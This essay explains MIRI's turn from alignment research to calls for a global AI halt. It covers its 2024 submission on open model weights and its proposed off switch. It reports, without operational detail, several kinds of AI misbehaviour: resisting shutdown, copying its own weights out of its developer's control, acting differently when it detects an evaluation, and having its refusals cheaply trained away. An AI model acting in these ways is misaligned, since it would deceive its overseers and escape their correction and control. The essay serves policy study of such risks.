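# MIRI's proposed halt to AI development and its position on open model weights

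## What is MIRI, and why did it turn from research to governance?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to enforce a global halt to the development and deployment of frontier AI, the most capable systems, possibly for decades. On its website, MIRI describes human extinction as the default outcome if companies build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Many developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads the weights can run and modify the model without asking anyone. MIRI's governance researchers regard the release of highly capable models' weights as a threat to any enforceable halt.

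Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, written in January 2024 by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, the founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped the assumption once he looked into it, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

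For some years the staff put most of their effort into building an audience. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning and AI gave rise to LessWrong, a discussion site that is still a centre of the field, and the institute ran an annual conference. In 2013 it took its present name and concentrated on mathematics. In *Corrigibility*, an example of this work that MIRI's *Research* page still features, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors asked how to design a machine that lets people switch it off. A machine with almost any goal will do worse at that goal after a shutdown, so it has a reason to stop people from using the off switch. If it is rewarded for shutting down, it has a reason to get the switch pressed. Soares and his co-authors analysed ways of scoring outcomes that might avoid both faults and preserve the shutdown behaviour in any new subsystem the machine built. They could not show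 that any of them met every condition.

Another paper, *Logical Induction*, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The probabilities are considered good if no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited money by trading at those prices. This work studied what sound reasoning is and was far removed from the neural networks that companies were starting to sell. In 2017, worried by the pace of investment and progress, MIRI added a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.

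### Why its leaders stopped expecting alignment in time

Bourgon's first reason for the change, given in the January 2024 update, is that researchers, including MIRI's own, understand far less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than the task is likely to require. MIRI thought most of the wider field was either working on questions outside the core difficulties or using approaches that assume those difficulties away.

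The second point is how little time MIRI thought it had. In a poll of most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years off and the mean 14.6, with one outlier at 52 years. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models of 2022 and 2023, had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and made it more plausible to them that a world-destroying system was at most a few algorithmic advances away. Solving the problem therefore seemed likely to take decades longer than the time available. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a longer statement of the danger, gives its research scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI this decade would bring "an unprecedented catastrophe".

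It took both pessimism about research and the events of 2023 to turn MIRI toward governments. Until recently, Bourgon wrote, MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because an agreement would so obviously be difficult to enact and enforce. The events of 2023 made one seem more achievable. In March, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs in a *TIME* article that was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

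These reasons are not equally well supported. The evidence that MIRI's own programme failed is the word of the people who ran it, who had every reason to wish otherwise, and I see no reason to doubt them. The claim that nobody else will succeed in time is a forecast about a whole field, and the update mostly states it and refers readers to earlier essays for the argument. The new hope in politics had the least support, resting on a week of web traffic, a signed sentence and a good meeting. Bourgon thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but chose it because every other plan he knew of looked worse.

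Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She accepted a short-term push on communications and policy, but thought MIRI's strength over the medium to long term was research. She wanted MIRI to produce technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and arguments aimed at government scientists and decision makers inside the AI companies. She expected more from those scientists and decision makers than from regulation over the next one to three years.

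The update sets three objectives. The first priority is policy, specifically an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Communications support that goal, and research continues at a lower priority. Bourgon would end the halt only once humanity's understanding has changed drastically and people can keep the systems out of the hands of "malicious or incautious actors". He did not mention publishing weights, but a system anyone may download would presumably fail the second condition.

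MIRI did not propose to give up on superintelligence for good. Bourgon wrote that never building it would be an enormous tragedy for humanity. Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

### "Shut it down"

On 29 May 2024 MIRI (2024) followed with its *Communications Strategy*, a more combative text by its communications manager. The objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because MIRI held that nothing less would prevent misaligned systems from destroying humanity. MIRI feared that political bargaining would weaken any serious bill until it was useless. It thought legislators would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they came to believe that the technology would kill everyone, "including their children".

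MIRI chose to be blunt, although advisers had told its communications manager to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. It rejected that advice partly because other organisations were already being diplomatic, while MIRI said many of their staff privately agreed with it. It also thought that audiences notice when someone is managing them. It accepted that bluntness might mean fewer invitations in the short term. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially those with a national security background, and then the general public. It would not organise protests. It also would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it expected that it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones.

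MIRI also made a smaller demand, for an off switch. This would be the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI activity worldwide, built before anyone decides to use it. Neither the communications strategy nor the January update states a position on open weights.

Alignment research did not stop entirely, but MIRI now describes it as a fairly small part of its activities.

### The Technical Governance Team

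A demand to shut down AI development does not specify which activities should stop, how an inspector could tell whether they had, or what a treaty would need to contain. The Technical Governance Team took on these questions. Thiergart founded it in February 2024, a month after her dissent appeared. The team looks much like what she had asked for, though MIRI does not present it as a concession to her. She has since left the post of research lead.

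MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page lists four goals: international coordination, security at AI developers, the ability to shut down dangerous development if there is broad agreement to do so, and better regulation. The security goal includes reducing harm from proliferation, the spread of AI capabilities to more actors. Much of the team's early work was modest compared with the demand for a shutdown. The team sent comments to US agencies on draft rules and guidance and studied what tests of AI models can and cannot establish.

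Three researchers wrote most of the relevant documents. According to MIRI's short biographies, Aaron Scher joined in July 2024 and works on international coordination and ways to verify agreements. Peter Barnett, who has a physics degree, joined in December 2022 to do technical alignment and, like the institute, moved to governance. David Abecassis designed video games and then studied competition between the United States and China before he joined.

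The team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists about 400 research questions and dates the start of MIRI's change of course to mid-2023, some months before the public announcement. It carries a notice that it reflects "the views of the Technical Governance Team, rather than MIRI overall", so its statements about the spread of models are not necessarily the views of Yudkowsky or Soares. Their views are probably close to the team's. MIRI published its own summary of the agenda in April 2026, and later that year its updates page carried a piece by Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on behalf of MIRI, although the agenda itself has no such endorsement.

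The main documents since the change of course are these:

- January 2024: the mission and strategy update.
- March 2024: a submission to a US government agency on open weights.
- 29 May 2024: the communications strategy.
- 2024: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart.
- 1 May 2025: *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher.
- July 2025: *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis.
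- 16 September 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, with a draft treaty among its online materials.
- November 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025).
- June 2026: *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper from the team.
- 16 September 2026: *One Year Closer*, an anniversary essay on the book by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026).

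### Weights, training and release

These documents use a few technical terms without explaining them, and an invented example covers most of them. Suppose a company wants to build a chatbot. It sets up a neural network with 70 billion weights, which start as random numbers. In training, the company's computers feed the network some text, have it predict the next word fragment, measure the error, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over 15 trillion fragments.

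Developers measure the size of such a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each fragment. Here that comes to 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Proposals for a halt focus heavily on chips because a run of that size is expensive and hard to hide.

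The network can now continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the company trains it further on sample conversations and graded answers until it follows instructions and refuses some requests, such as for help making a nerve agent. If post-training uses a billion fragments, the same rule gives about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1/15,000 of the first run. Leading developers often use far more computation than that, but useful changes to a model can take this little. MIRI's draft agreements also count as post-training any further training of a model that existed before the agreement came into force.

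Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and each fragment of an answer takes roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations per fragment. One well-equipped server can run the model.

While the weights stay on the company's own machines, users send questions and receive answers, and the company keeps control. It can log requests, block a customer, correct a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off. If the company posts the weights online, the chatbot becomes an open-weight model, whether or not the company also publishes its code and training data. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

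A month later the company discovers that, with the right prompting, the model does explain how to make the nerve agent. It can replace the file on its website with a corrected version, but the copies people have already downloaded still work. The company cannot withdraw or update those copies, or see what anyone asks them. People who have them can also do their own post-training, including training that removes the refusals. They pay only the small cost of that post-training, not the large cost of training the original model. A licence may forbid this, but it cannot prevent it.

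A thief who copied the weights from the company's servers would gain the same freedom, and Barnett and Scher treat theft as a route to proliferation too. They are also concerned about systems with no direct harmful use. They argue that if a model can help with AI research, its spread lets more groups work at the frontier, so more people would have to cooperate for a pause to work.

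## What did MIRI say about open weights before it proposed a treaty?

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that planned to give its work away. Sam Altman, who chaired it with Elon Musk, told the journalist Steven Levy that its AI would probably surpass human intelligence but would be "open source and useable by everyone". Levy asked whether that would help a Dr Evil. Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. He worried more about a single AI vastly more powerful than any other.

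Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was close to the worst possible response to the danger. In a 2023 interview he said the problem was that nobody knew how to build a safe AI, and never that secret elites might get hold of AI. There would therefore be no good AIs to restrain the bad one. Borrowing Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon, Yudkowsky said, "Open sourcing all the demon summoning circles is not the correct solution."

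He also expected that any AI people managed to align would have to run within careful limits, with less computation than its operators could give it. He argued that an AI strong enough to stop others from building dangerous systems would be safe only within those limits, and that anyone with a copy, including a thief, could remove them. If he is right, publishing a powerful system is dangerous even when its makers have aligned it.

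Yudkowsky was looking back seven years, and hindsight may have sharpened his view. MIRI's public reaction at the time was friendly. In MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), a staff member who had talked with Altman welcomed OpenAI, expressed optimism about the alignment research it would do, and did not object to openness. In November 2021, the staff member struck out the optimistic sentence as misleading and recalled feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism".

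The fullest published objection from that month came from outside MIRI, in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). It imagines a race between Dr Good, who tests her AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves years. If Dr Good also publishes her unfinished designs, he can download them and switch on the AI while she is still testing, so openness lets the most careless person in the world determine how soon the AI is used.

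Alexander made the argument conditional on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in a very short time, and on such an AI being hard to control. He thought OpenAI's plan would make sense if progress were slow and control easy, because it would stop any one owner from gaining too much power. He ended by hoping that the founders knew something he did not.

He worried that an unfinished design would reach a careless builder too early. Yudkowsky's argument also covers a finished, working system, such as a published model, so it is the more direct precursor to the later dispute about weights.

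At least one of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever, accepted the objection, agreeing in a message quoted by Willison (2024) that open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous builder with enough hardware if there were a hard takeoff and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the meantime, partly because it helped with recruitment.

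### The submission of March 2024

By 2024 OpenAI kept the weights of its leading models private, while Meta, Mistral and others were publishing theirs. In October 2023 President Biden had signed an executive order requiring a public consultation on publishing weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, ran the consultation and published nine groups of questions in February 2024 as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. MIRI replied with *Re: NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a ten-page letter dated 27 March. It covers nine individual questions, but none from the group on the benefits of open weights.

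MIRI began by conceding that current AI systems probably posed no catastrophic risk because they were not capable enough. It was writing to set a precedent for later systems, under which developers should release weights only if they can be confident that the release will not cause significant harm.

NTIA asked whether weights comparable to those of closed models were likely to become public. MIRI expected that they would, especially without regulation. Developers had repeatedly released weights, from OpenAI's GPT-2 to xAI's Grok-1, and the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked. Training was also getting cheaper, so more groups would be able to make and release such models. To estimate the delay, MIRI compared GPT-3.5, a closed model from March 2022, with Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from December 2023 that seemed about as capable. The gap was 21 months, which MIRI rounded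 to two years. At that pace, open-weight models would match the closed models of early 2024 by early 2026. MIRI called the estimate naive, since it rested on one pair of models. Three other organisations gave NTIA estimates of six to 18 months.

MIRI said that the form of access affects the risk only while the developer hosts the model and can monitor its use. Other AI systems could do the monitoring to protect privacy. Monitoring is an imperfect defence because users can still trick a hosted model into misbehaving. Once the weights are public, however, the developer can't monitor use at all, and users can cheaply remove the model's refusals.

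NTIA also asked whether anyone could regain control of weights after release. MIRI called release "an irreversible action" because from then on anyone can use the weights, including malicious or careless people. It knew of two lines of research that might reduce the problem. One would make models that run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked copy would be useless elsewhere. The other would produce "self-destructing" models, which resist fine-tuning for specified tasks. MIRI found the second approach promising, but thought it could at best make a model safe if the model had no dangerous abilities to begin with.

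MIRI argued that developers do not know exactly what they are releasing, which is the main reason irreversibility matters. No method reliably determines a model's capabilities before training, and none can rule out unexpected ones afterwards. New prompting techniques, further training and software that lets a model use tools can all bring out abilities that its developers never saw. Developers cannot restrict copies that are already public, so a decision to release has to remain sound even after people invent new techniques.

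This is the strongest part of the submission because it does not depend on AI escaping human control. Taken strictly, it would also count against releasing weak models, since nobody can rule out unexpected abilities in those either. MIRI did not take it that far. It said that open weights let many more outside researchers study how models work and how to make them safer, which it considered an important reason to make current models more open. Applying the argument therefore requires an estimate of how much later techniques could add to a given model's abilities, which MIRI did not supply.

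### Misuse and loss of control

MIRI thought the main catastrophic danger from the AI systems of 2024 was misuse. Malicious people might use them to work on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, attack computer systems or spread misinformation. An AI can tailor its explanations to the user, combine facts in ways a search engine cannot, and carry out parts of an attack itself. The loss of monitoring and the cheap removal of refusals matter most for misuse, because both help people who intend harm.

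MIRI was concerned about losing control of future models through self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies its own weights to a place where nobody can monitor or secure it. MIRI thought that probably no system at the time could do this. A closed model might also exfiltrate itself, but releasing the weights increases the number of people running the model without good security. MIRI wrote that large developers might eventually learn to contain such a system, but that smaller or less careful groups would be less likely to. Alexander's Dr Amoral had posed the same problem in 2015.

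The two dangers also call for different tests. MIRI suggested that evaluators could check for misuse by trying to get the model's help with dangerous tasks, using every feasible enhancement. If they fail, and have good reason to think they have drawn out the model's full abilities, they may consider it safe in this respect. MIRI warned that techniques discovered later could still invalidate that conclusion.

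Such a test works less well for loss of control, because a model that realises it is being evaluated may behave differently. MIRI cited signs of this awareness in Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had just released. MIRI's preferred remedy was for researchers to study a model's internal workings until they could show that it lacked the mechanisms for certain dangerous behaviour. Nobody could do that in 2024, and fine-tuning might restore the missing mechanisms. One model noticing a test is weak evidence that future models will deceive their evaluators, but it does show that a clean test result may be less reliable than it seems.

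### What MIRI asked for

In the submission, MIRI wanted developers to withhold the weights of any model that could meaningfully help malicious people cause significant harm, or lead careless people to cause it by accident. It did not ask for a ban on all open weights. It also did not call for a halt or a treaty, though it had made an international halt its first priority in January.

MIRI supported its position by citing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which call for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. If a model is acceptable only with those safeguards, MIRI reasoned, publishing its weights cannot be acceptable, because the safeguards do not come with them. MIRI wanted developers to show rigorously that their tests draw out a model's full abilities, measure the dangerous ones and cover every way it could do unacceptable harm. It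 also wanted them to understand a powerful model's likely abilities before training it.

MIRI asked the government to monitor and audit developers, and to prevent releases against the public interest. It also proposed that the government fund limited access to the internals of powerful models, so that safety research could continue while the weights stayed secure. The government could do this, for instance, through the National AI Research Resource, a public programme that gives researchers computing power.

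NTIA had also asked whether the amount of computation used in training was a good way to decide which models to regulate. The executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. MIRI thought this was adequate for now for deciding which developers should share safety information. But it estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations could be matched two years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁵, well under the threshold. MIRI wanted a regulator with the power and duty to change thresholds quickly, based on forecasts. It would have preferred to measure dangerous abilities directly, but no one knew how to do that.

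### What NTIA concluded

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and be ready to act. It judged releases by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that posed by existing tools and models.

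NTIA agreed with MIRI on much, but its main text does not mention MIRI, so the agreement does not show that MIRI influenced NTIA. NTIA accepted that nobody can feasibly reverse a release, that developers can no longer see what users do, and that users can remove safeguards. It cited an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. It also expected any numerical threshold to become outdated, and noted that Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights outperformed the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests.

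On misuse, NTIA found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than information already on the internet, though it expected that this might change. It said very little about loss of control. In an endnote, it called the risk "as-yet speculative" and declined to discuss it in depth, saying that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently. It did acknowledge that people with open weights can remove safeguards and give a model more permissions than its developer intended. NTIA's description of agents was reasonable in July 2024, but agents have since become much more capable, so it no longer justifies leaving out loss of control.

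MIRI and NTIA disagreed mainly about what to do while the evidence is missing. MIRI wanted developers to establish that a model was safe before releasing it, whereas NTIA wanted significant evidence of danger before any restriction. NTIA reasoned that restrictions would hamper safety research and slow innovation, and might drive talent abroad. But it recognised that evidence of danger might appear only after someone had built or released the model, and that restrictions work best before a capability reaches the public.

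NTIA's answer was to watch the leading closed models, since open-weight models tend to match them within months or years, an interval it called the "policymaking runway". In its example, officials track how much training a person would need to make a weapon with an AI's help, and how easily that person could buy the materials. If someone with a relevant master's degree could do it with materials on unrestricted sale, the government should consider restricting the models or the materials. The plan depends on officials spotting the danger and acting within the runway, but NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. It offered no similar example for loss of control, the risk for which MIRI thought tests were least reliable.

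NTIA said that if other countries able to build such models kept publishing their weights, the risks would remain whatever the United States did. MIRI's submission had not addressed this problem.

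## What is an AI off switch, and why does MIRI prefer it to the alternatives?

MIRI's governance team took up the international problem in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, thirteen months after the letter to NTIA. Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and argue for an off switch that leads to a halt. They wrote mainly for US national security officials and governance researchers. Most of the document is research questions, and they mark about 40% of them as especially important.

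### Being able to stop, and stopping

The off switch is the means to stop dangerous AI activity worldwide, and the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might control it. A halt follows if whoever controls the off switch uses it. A country could therefore help to build the off switch without agreeing that anyone should use it now or ever.

Barnett and Scher want a halt, but they ask for the off switch first because they saw too little political support for a halt in 2025, and because governments would need to build much of the infrastructure before a crisis. They also hoped the smaller request would attract people who do not share their fear of misaligned AI. For example, a government that can find large computing sites, check what they are running and shut them down could use the same powers against terrorists. Barnett and Scher think it "should be uncontroversial"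 that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to.

An AI off switch requires inspections, chip tracking and new powers over private companies. Few people would object to the ability to halt AI development in the abstract, but people can object to these measures even if nobody ever orders a halt. Anyone who opposes a halt also has a reason to oppose preparations that make one easier. Barnett and Scher accept that someone might abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, and to address this they propose a multilateral system in which many states enforce the same rules on each other. They regard winning over decision makers as the hardest part of the project.

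Nobody has designed an off switch yet. The authors admit that off-switch plans "currently don't have a concrete goal". They ask what a minimal version would look like, perhaps one that works only inside the United States, and whether a US president who wanted to halt AI tomorrow could do it. They also ask how many false alarms would be tolerable, given that acting too late could be fatal.

MIRI has since asked for more. In April 2026, its *Summary* of the agenda called a global halt the only sufficient response and presented the off switch as the place to start if a halt is not yet politically feasible.

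American politicians have proposed something that sounds similar. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, when Hall asked several experts what such a switch would involve for *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation thought it technically trivial at a single site, where "you literally unplug a cable", but almost impossible on a global scale, which is the scale MIRI's off switch has to work on.

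Even the local version may be harder than Vermeer suggests. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could both quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a moderately dangerous system running on hardware they can identify. In two recent cases, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection, and the legal authority for an order is uncertain. If companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. They leave aside an emergency so grave that officials would disregard the law, so their report answers only part of the question about the president. But it suggests that the United States lacks some of the domestic machinery that an international off switch would depend on.

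### The three stages of a halt

Barnett and Scher divide a halt into acute risk mitigation, a short-term pause and a long-term moratorium.

Acute risk mitigation is the response to an emergency, for example an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. Governments would have to find it, shut it down and stop it from acquiring money or computing capacity, perhaps through identity checks at cloud providers. If humanity survives such an event, it might be a "warning shot" that creates support for a halt, though MIRI cautions that evidence that alarms some people leaves others unmoved. Governments could also skip this stage by halting development before any emergency, and MIRI points out that a warning shot may never come.

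The difficulty of an emergency shutdown depends on where the AI is running. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it relatively straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres. If copies have spread across personal computers, they do not know whether it is feasible. The options they list for further research are shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and pervasive cyber weapons. All of these would harm many people who had nothing to do with the AI, which is a good reason to act before copies spread.

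The short-term pause would last months to years. Governments would forbid dangerous development and deployment, mainly by controlling AI chips, which only a few companies can make. The pause would give governments time to negotiate and to build something more durable.

Who should pause first depends on how far ahead the United States is. With a long lead, it could stop alone and use the time to negotiate, and what it gave up by stopping would show other countries that it took the danger seriously. With a short lead, China would have to stop at the same time. The 2025 agenda leaves the order open. By April 2026, MIRI thought an international pause was probably safer and more politically viable than a domestic one.

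The long-term moratorium would last for years, decades or even centuries. It would have to be global and survive changes of government, and Barnett and Scher say it must be stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Some AI work would continue, such as developing narrow systems for biology and medicine, and more would be permitted as understanding improved. A single international project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, might also develop advanced AI slowly under close supervision.

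Cheating and better algorithms could both weaken a moratorium. To guard against cheating, MIRI wants to lengthen the "breakout time", which is how long a violator would need to carry out a prohibited activity. One way to do this is to dismantle part of the chip supply chain. As better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous system, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller collections of chips, unless governments also restricted research on algorithms.

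Governments could lift the halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe. Barnett and Scher do not define a test for this. They say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems, and they expect new ones to appear. Without an agreed test, countries could disagree for years about whether they had met the condition, and a government that wanted to leave could announce that it was confident enough.

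### What the machinery would consist of

In their 2025 paper on technical requirements, Barnett and colleagues list the parts of an off switch. They treat restricting training, inference and post-training as separate abilities because a halt may need different controls at different times. For instance, if dangerous models already exist, limits on training come too late, and authorities have to control who runs the models.

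The paper lists 35 measures in six groups and grades how ready the technology for each one is. A high grade means that there are no technological hurdles, and a low grade means that there is no working prototype or that important details are undefined. Fifteen measures get a high grade, twelve a medium grade and eight a low grade.

| Group | Examples graded high | Examples graded low |
|---|---|---|
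| Chip location | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Location tracking built into chips |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new factories; verifiably shutting factories down | Checking that new chips contain working control features |
| Monitoring of computing | Setting limits on training computation; controls at data centres | Monitoring through software; restricting consumer computers |
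| Other monitoring | Mandatory reporting; whistleblowers; espionage | Automated auditors |
| Limiting proliferation | Limiting open release; access for selected users | Models that run only on certain hardware; models that resist fine-tuning |
| Research | Tracking key researchers; instructing AI models not to speed up AI research | None |

The grades are preliminary and cover only the technology, not whether a free country would accept each measure. Tracking the movements of key researchers gets a high grade because it is technically easy. Limiting open release does too, because a government can forbid the publication of weights without any new technology. The two inventions that might make powerful weights safe to publish, or at least harder to misuse, both get a low grade. MIRI had pointed NTIA to both lines of research in 2024.

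The paper then covers the measures that five plans would need. Three of the plans come from other writers. The other two are new, and comparing them is useful because one assumes that governments act early and the other assumes that they act late.

The early plan is a moratorium on making new AI chips. When the paper appeared, forecasters expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If dangerous AI needs hardware that nobody has built yet, closing a few dozen advanced factories could delay it, perhaps by decades, but the plan loses value every year the factories keep running. Rival states could check compliance from satellite images and electricity use, without inspecting anyone's software. As a last resort, a country might impose the moratorium on others.

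In the late plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and has done substantial harm. They deal with the emergency and then impose worldwide monitoring of computing. The authors hope the monitoring could exempt consumer computers, but that might not be possible if sufficiently advanced models had already spread or if dangerous work needed very little computation.

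The paper treats security for weights and restrictions on open release as essential for most of the five plans. Most plans also rely on at least one technology that the paper gives a low grade, so building the off switch would require some research.

### The four scenarios

The agenda's case for a halt rests on a comparison with three other paths.

In the US National Project, the government takes charge of American AI development and races to build superintelligence. It hopes to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority that no other country can challenge, and to use it to stop rival projects. Barnett and Scher take the idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. They think the US government may well try it but would probably fail, because the project would have to avoid every one of several dangers. China might overtake the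 project, thieves might spread its technology, or a rival might start a war to stop it. Progress might stall for lack of chips, or the AI might be misaligned. Even an obedient superintelligence might not overcome nuclear deterrence, and whoever controlled it might seize power at home.

Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies make the main decisions and governments intervene little. MIRI still described the world this way in April 2026. It doubts that the arrangement can last, arguing that governments will not leave weapons-relevant technology to private firms indefinitely. It can imagine Light-Touch ending in American dominance, in defences strong enough to make everyone else's AI tolerable, or in an agreement under which the United States and China advance slowly while monitoring each other. MIRI argues that all three endings require alignment to be a relatively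 easy problem.

In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead, through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, by destroying data centres. The idea resembles the "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to spy on it and disrupt it. Even if no country sought military dominance, several might rush toward superintelligence to get rich.

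Barnett and Scher rate the four scenarios as follows:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are the judgments of the paper's authors, who don't attach probabilities to the rating words and say the ratings follow mainly from the general description of each scenario.

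The off switch is rated best or equal best in every column. This seems to be partly because the authors assume the halt works when they rate it. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback in a separate column, where it does not affect the ratings. By contrast, the National Project's ratings are high because the authors count the many ways it could go wrong. A fairer comparison would also count the ways a halt could fail, including a dispute over cheating that leads to war.

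The worst rating in the top row is the "Mid" for lock-in. The authors are more optimistic in their text, where they write that a jointly built off switch carries relatively little risk of authoritarian control. MIRI repeated this in 2026, calling the risk "relatively low". But the authors also warn that central control of computing poses a major risk of authoritarian control, so "Mid" seems the better summary.

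### Where open release enters

Of the scenarios compared, open weights matter most in Light-Touch. Barnett and Scher expect that path to include the open release of highly capable models, which would greatly increase the danger from malicious people, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons. This is a large part of why they rate its misuse risk high. They doubt defensive technology could keep up, because some weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. MIRI's 2026 summary repeats the argument and adds that releasing advanced models would gravely threaten national and international security.

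The rating depends on a forecast that companies will keep publishing weights as models become more capable, and that governments will let them. The record MIRI gave NTIA in 2024 makes this forecast reasonable. It could still be wrong, even without a halt, if companies decide that their best models are too valuable or too dangerous to give away.

Barnett and Scher rate misuse as low in the other three scenarios, all of which involve restricted access to powerful models. An American national project would guard its weights from rivals, who could otherwise use open models and published training methods to catch up. Countries that relied on threats of sabotage might also agree to restrict open release. The misuse ratings therefore support keeping dangerous weights closed, but they don't favor a halt over a closed national project. Barnett and Scher's case for preferring a halt depends on the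 risks of war and loss of control.

Open release also matters for loss of control, because it increases the number of groups that would have to stop. One of the agenda's open questions is how much spread would make an off switch infeasible. The agenda does not suggest that every published model is a threat. It includes the questions of how developers might train highly capable models that are safe to release, and whether hosted access could provide most of the benefits of openness.

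### If alignment is easier than MIRI thinks

An appendix to the agenda lists the assumptions the authors think their argument depends on. They assume that a halt is politically and technically feasible, that alignment is hard, that defences will often fail against AI-enabled weapons, and that AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade. They say that serious errors in these assumptions would change their plans, but they do not work out how the ratings would change.

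As a rough test, suppose alignment turned out to be so easy that the risk of losing control was low in every scenario. This assumption favors the alternatives, because MIRI warns that a rushed project could fail even if alignment is easy. The off switch would still have the best or equal best rating for misuse, war and lock-in, so the order of the table would not change.

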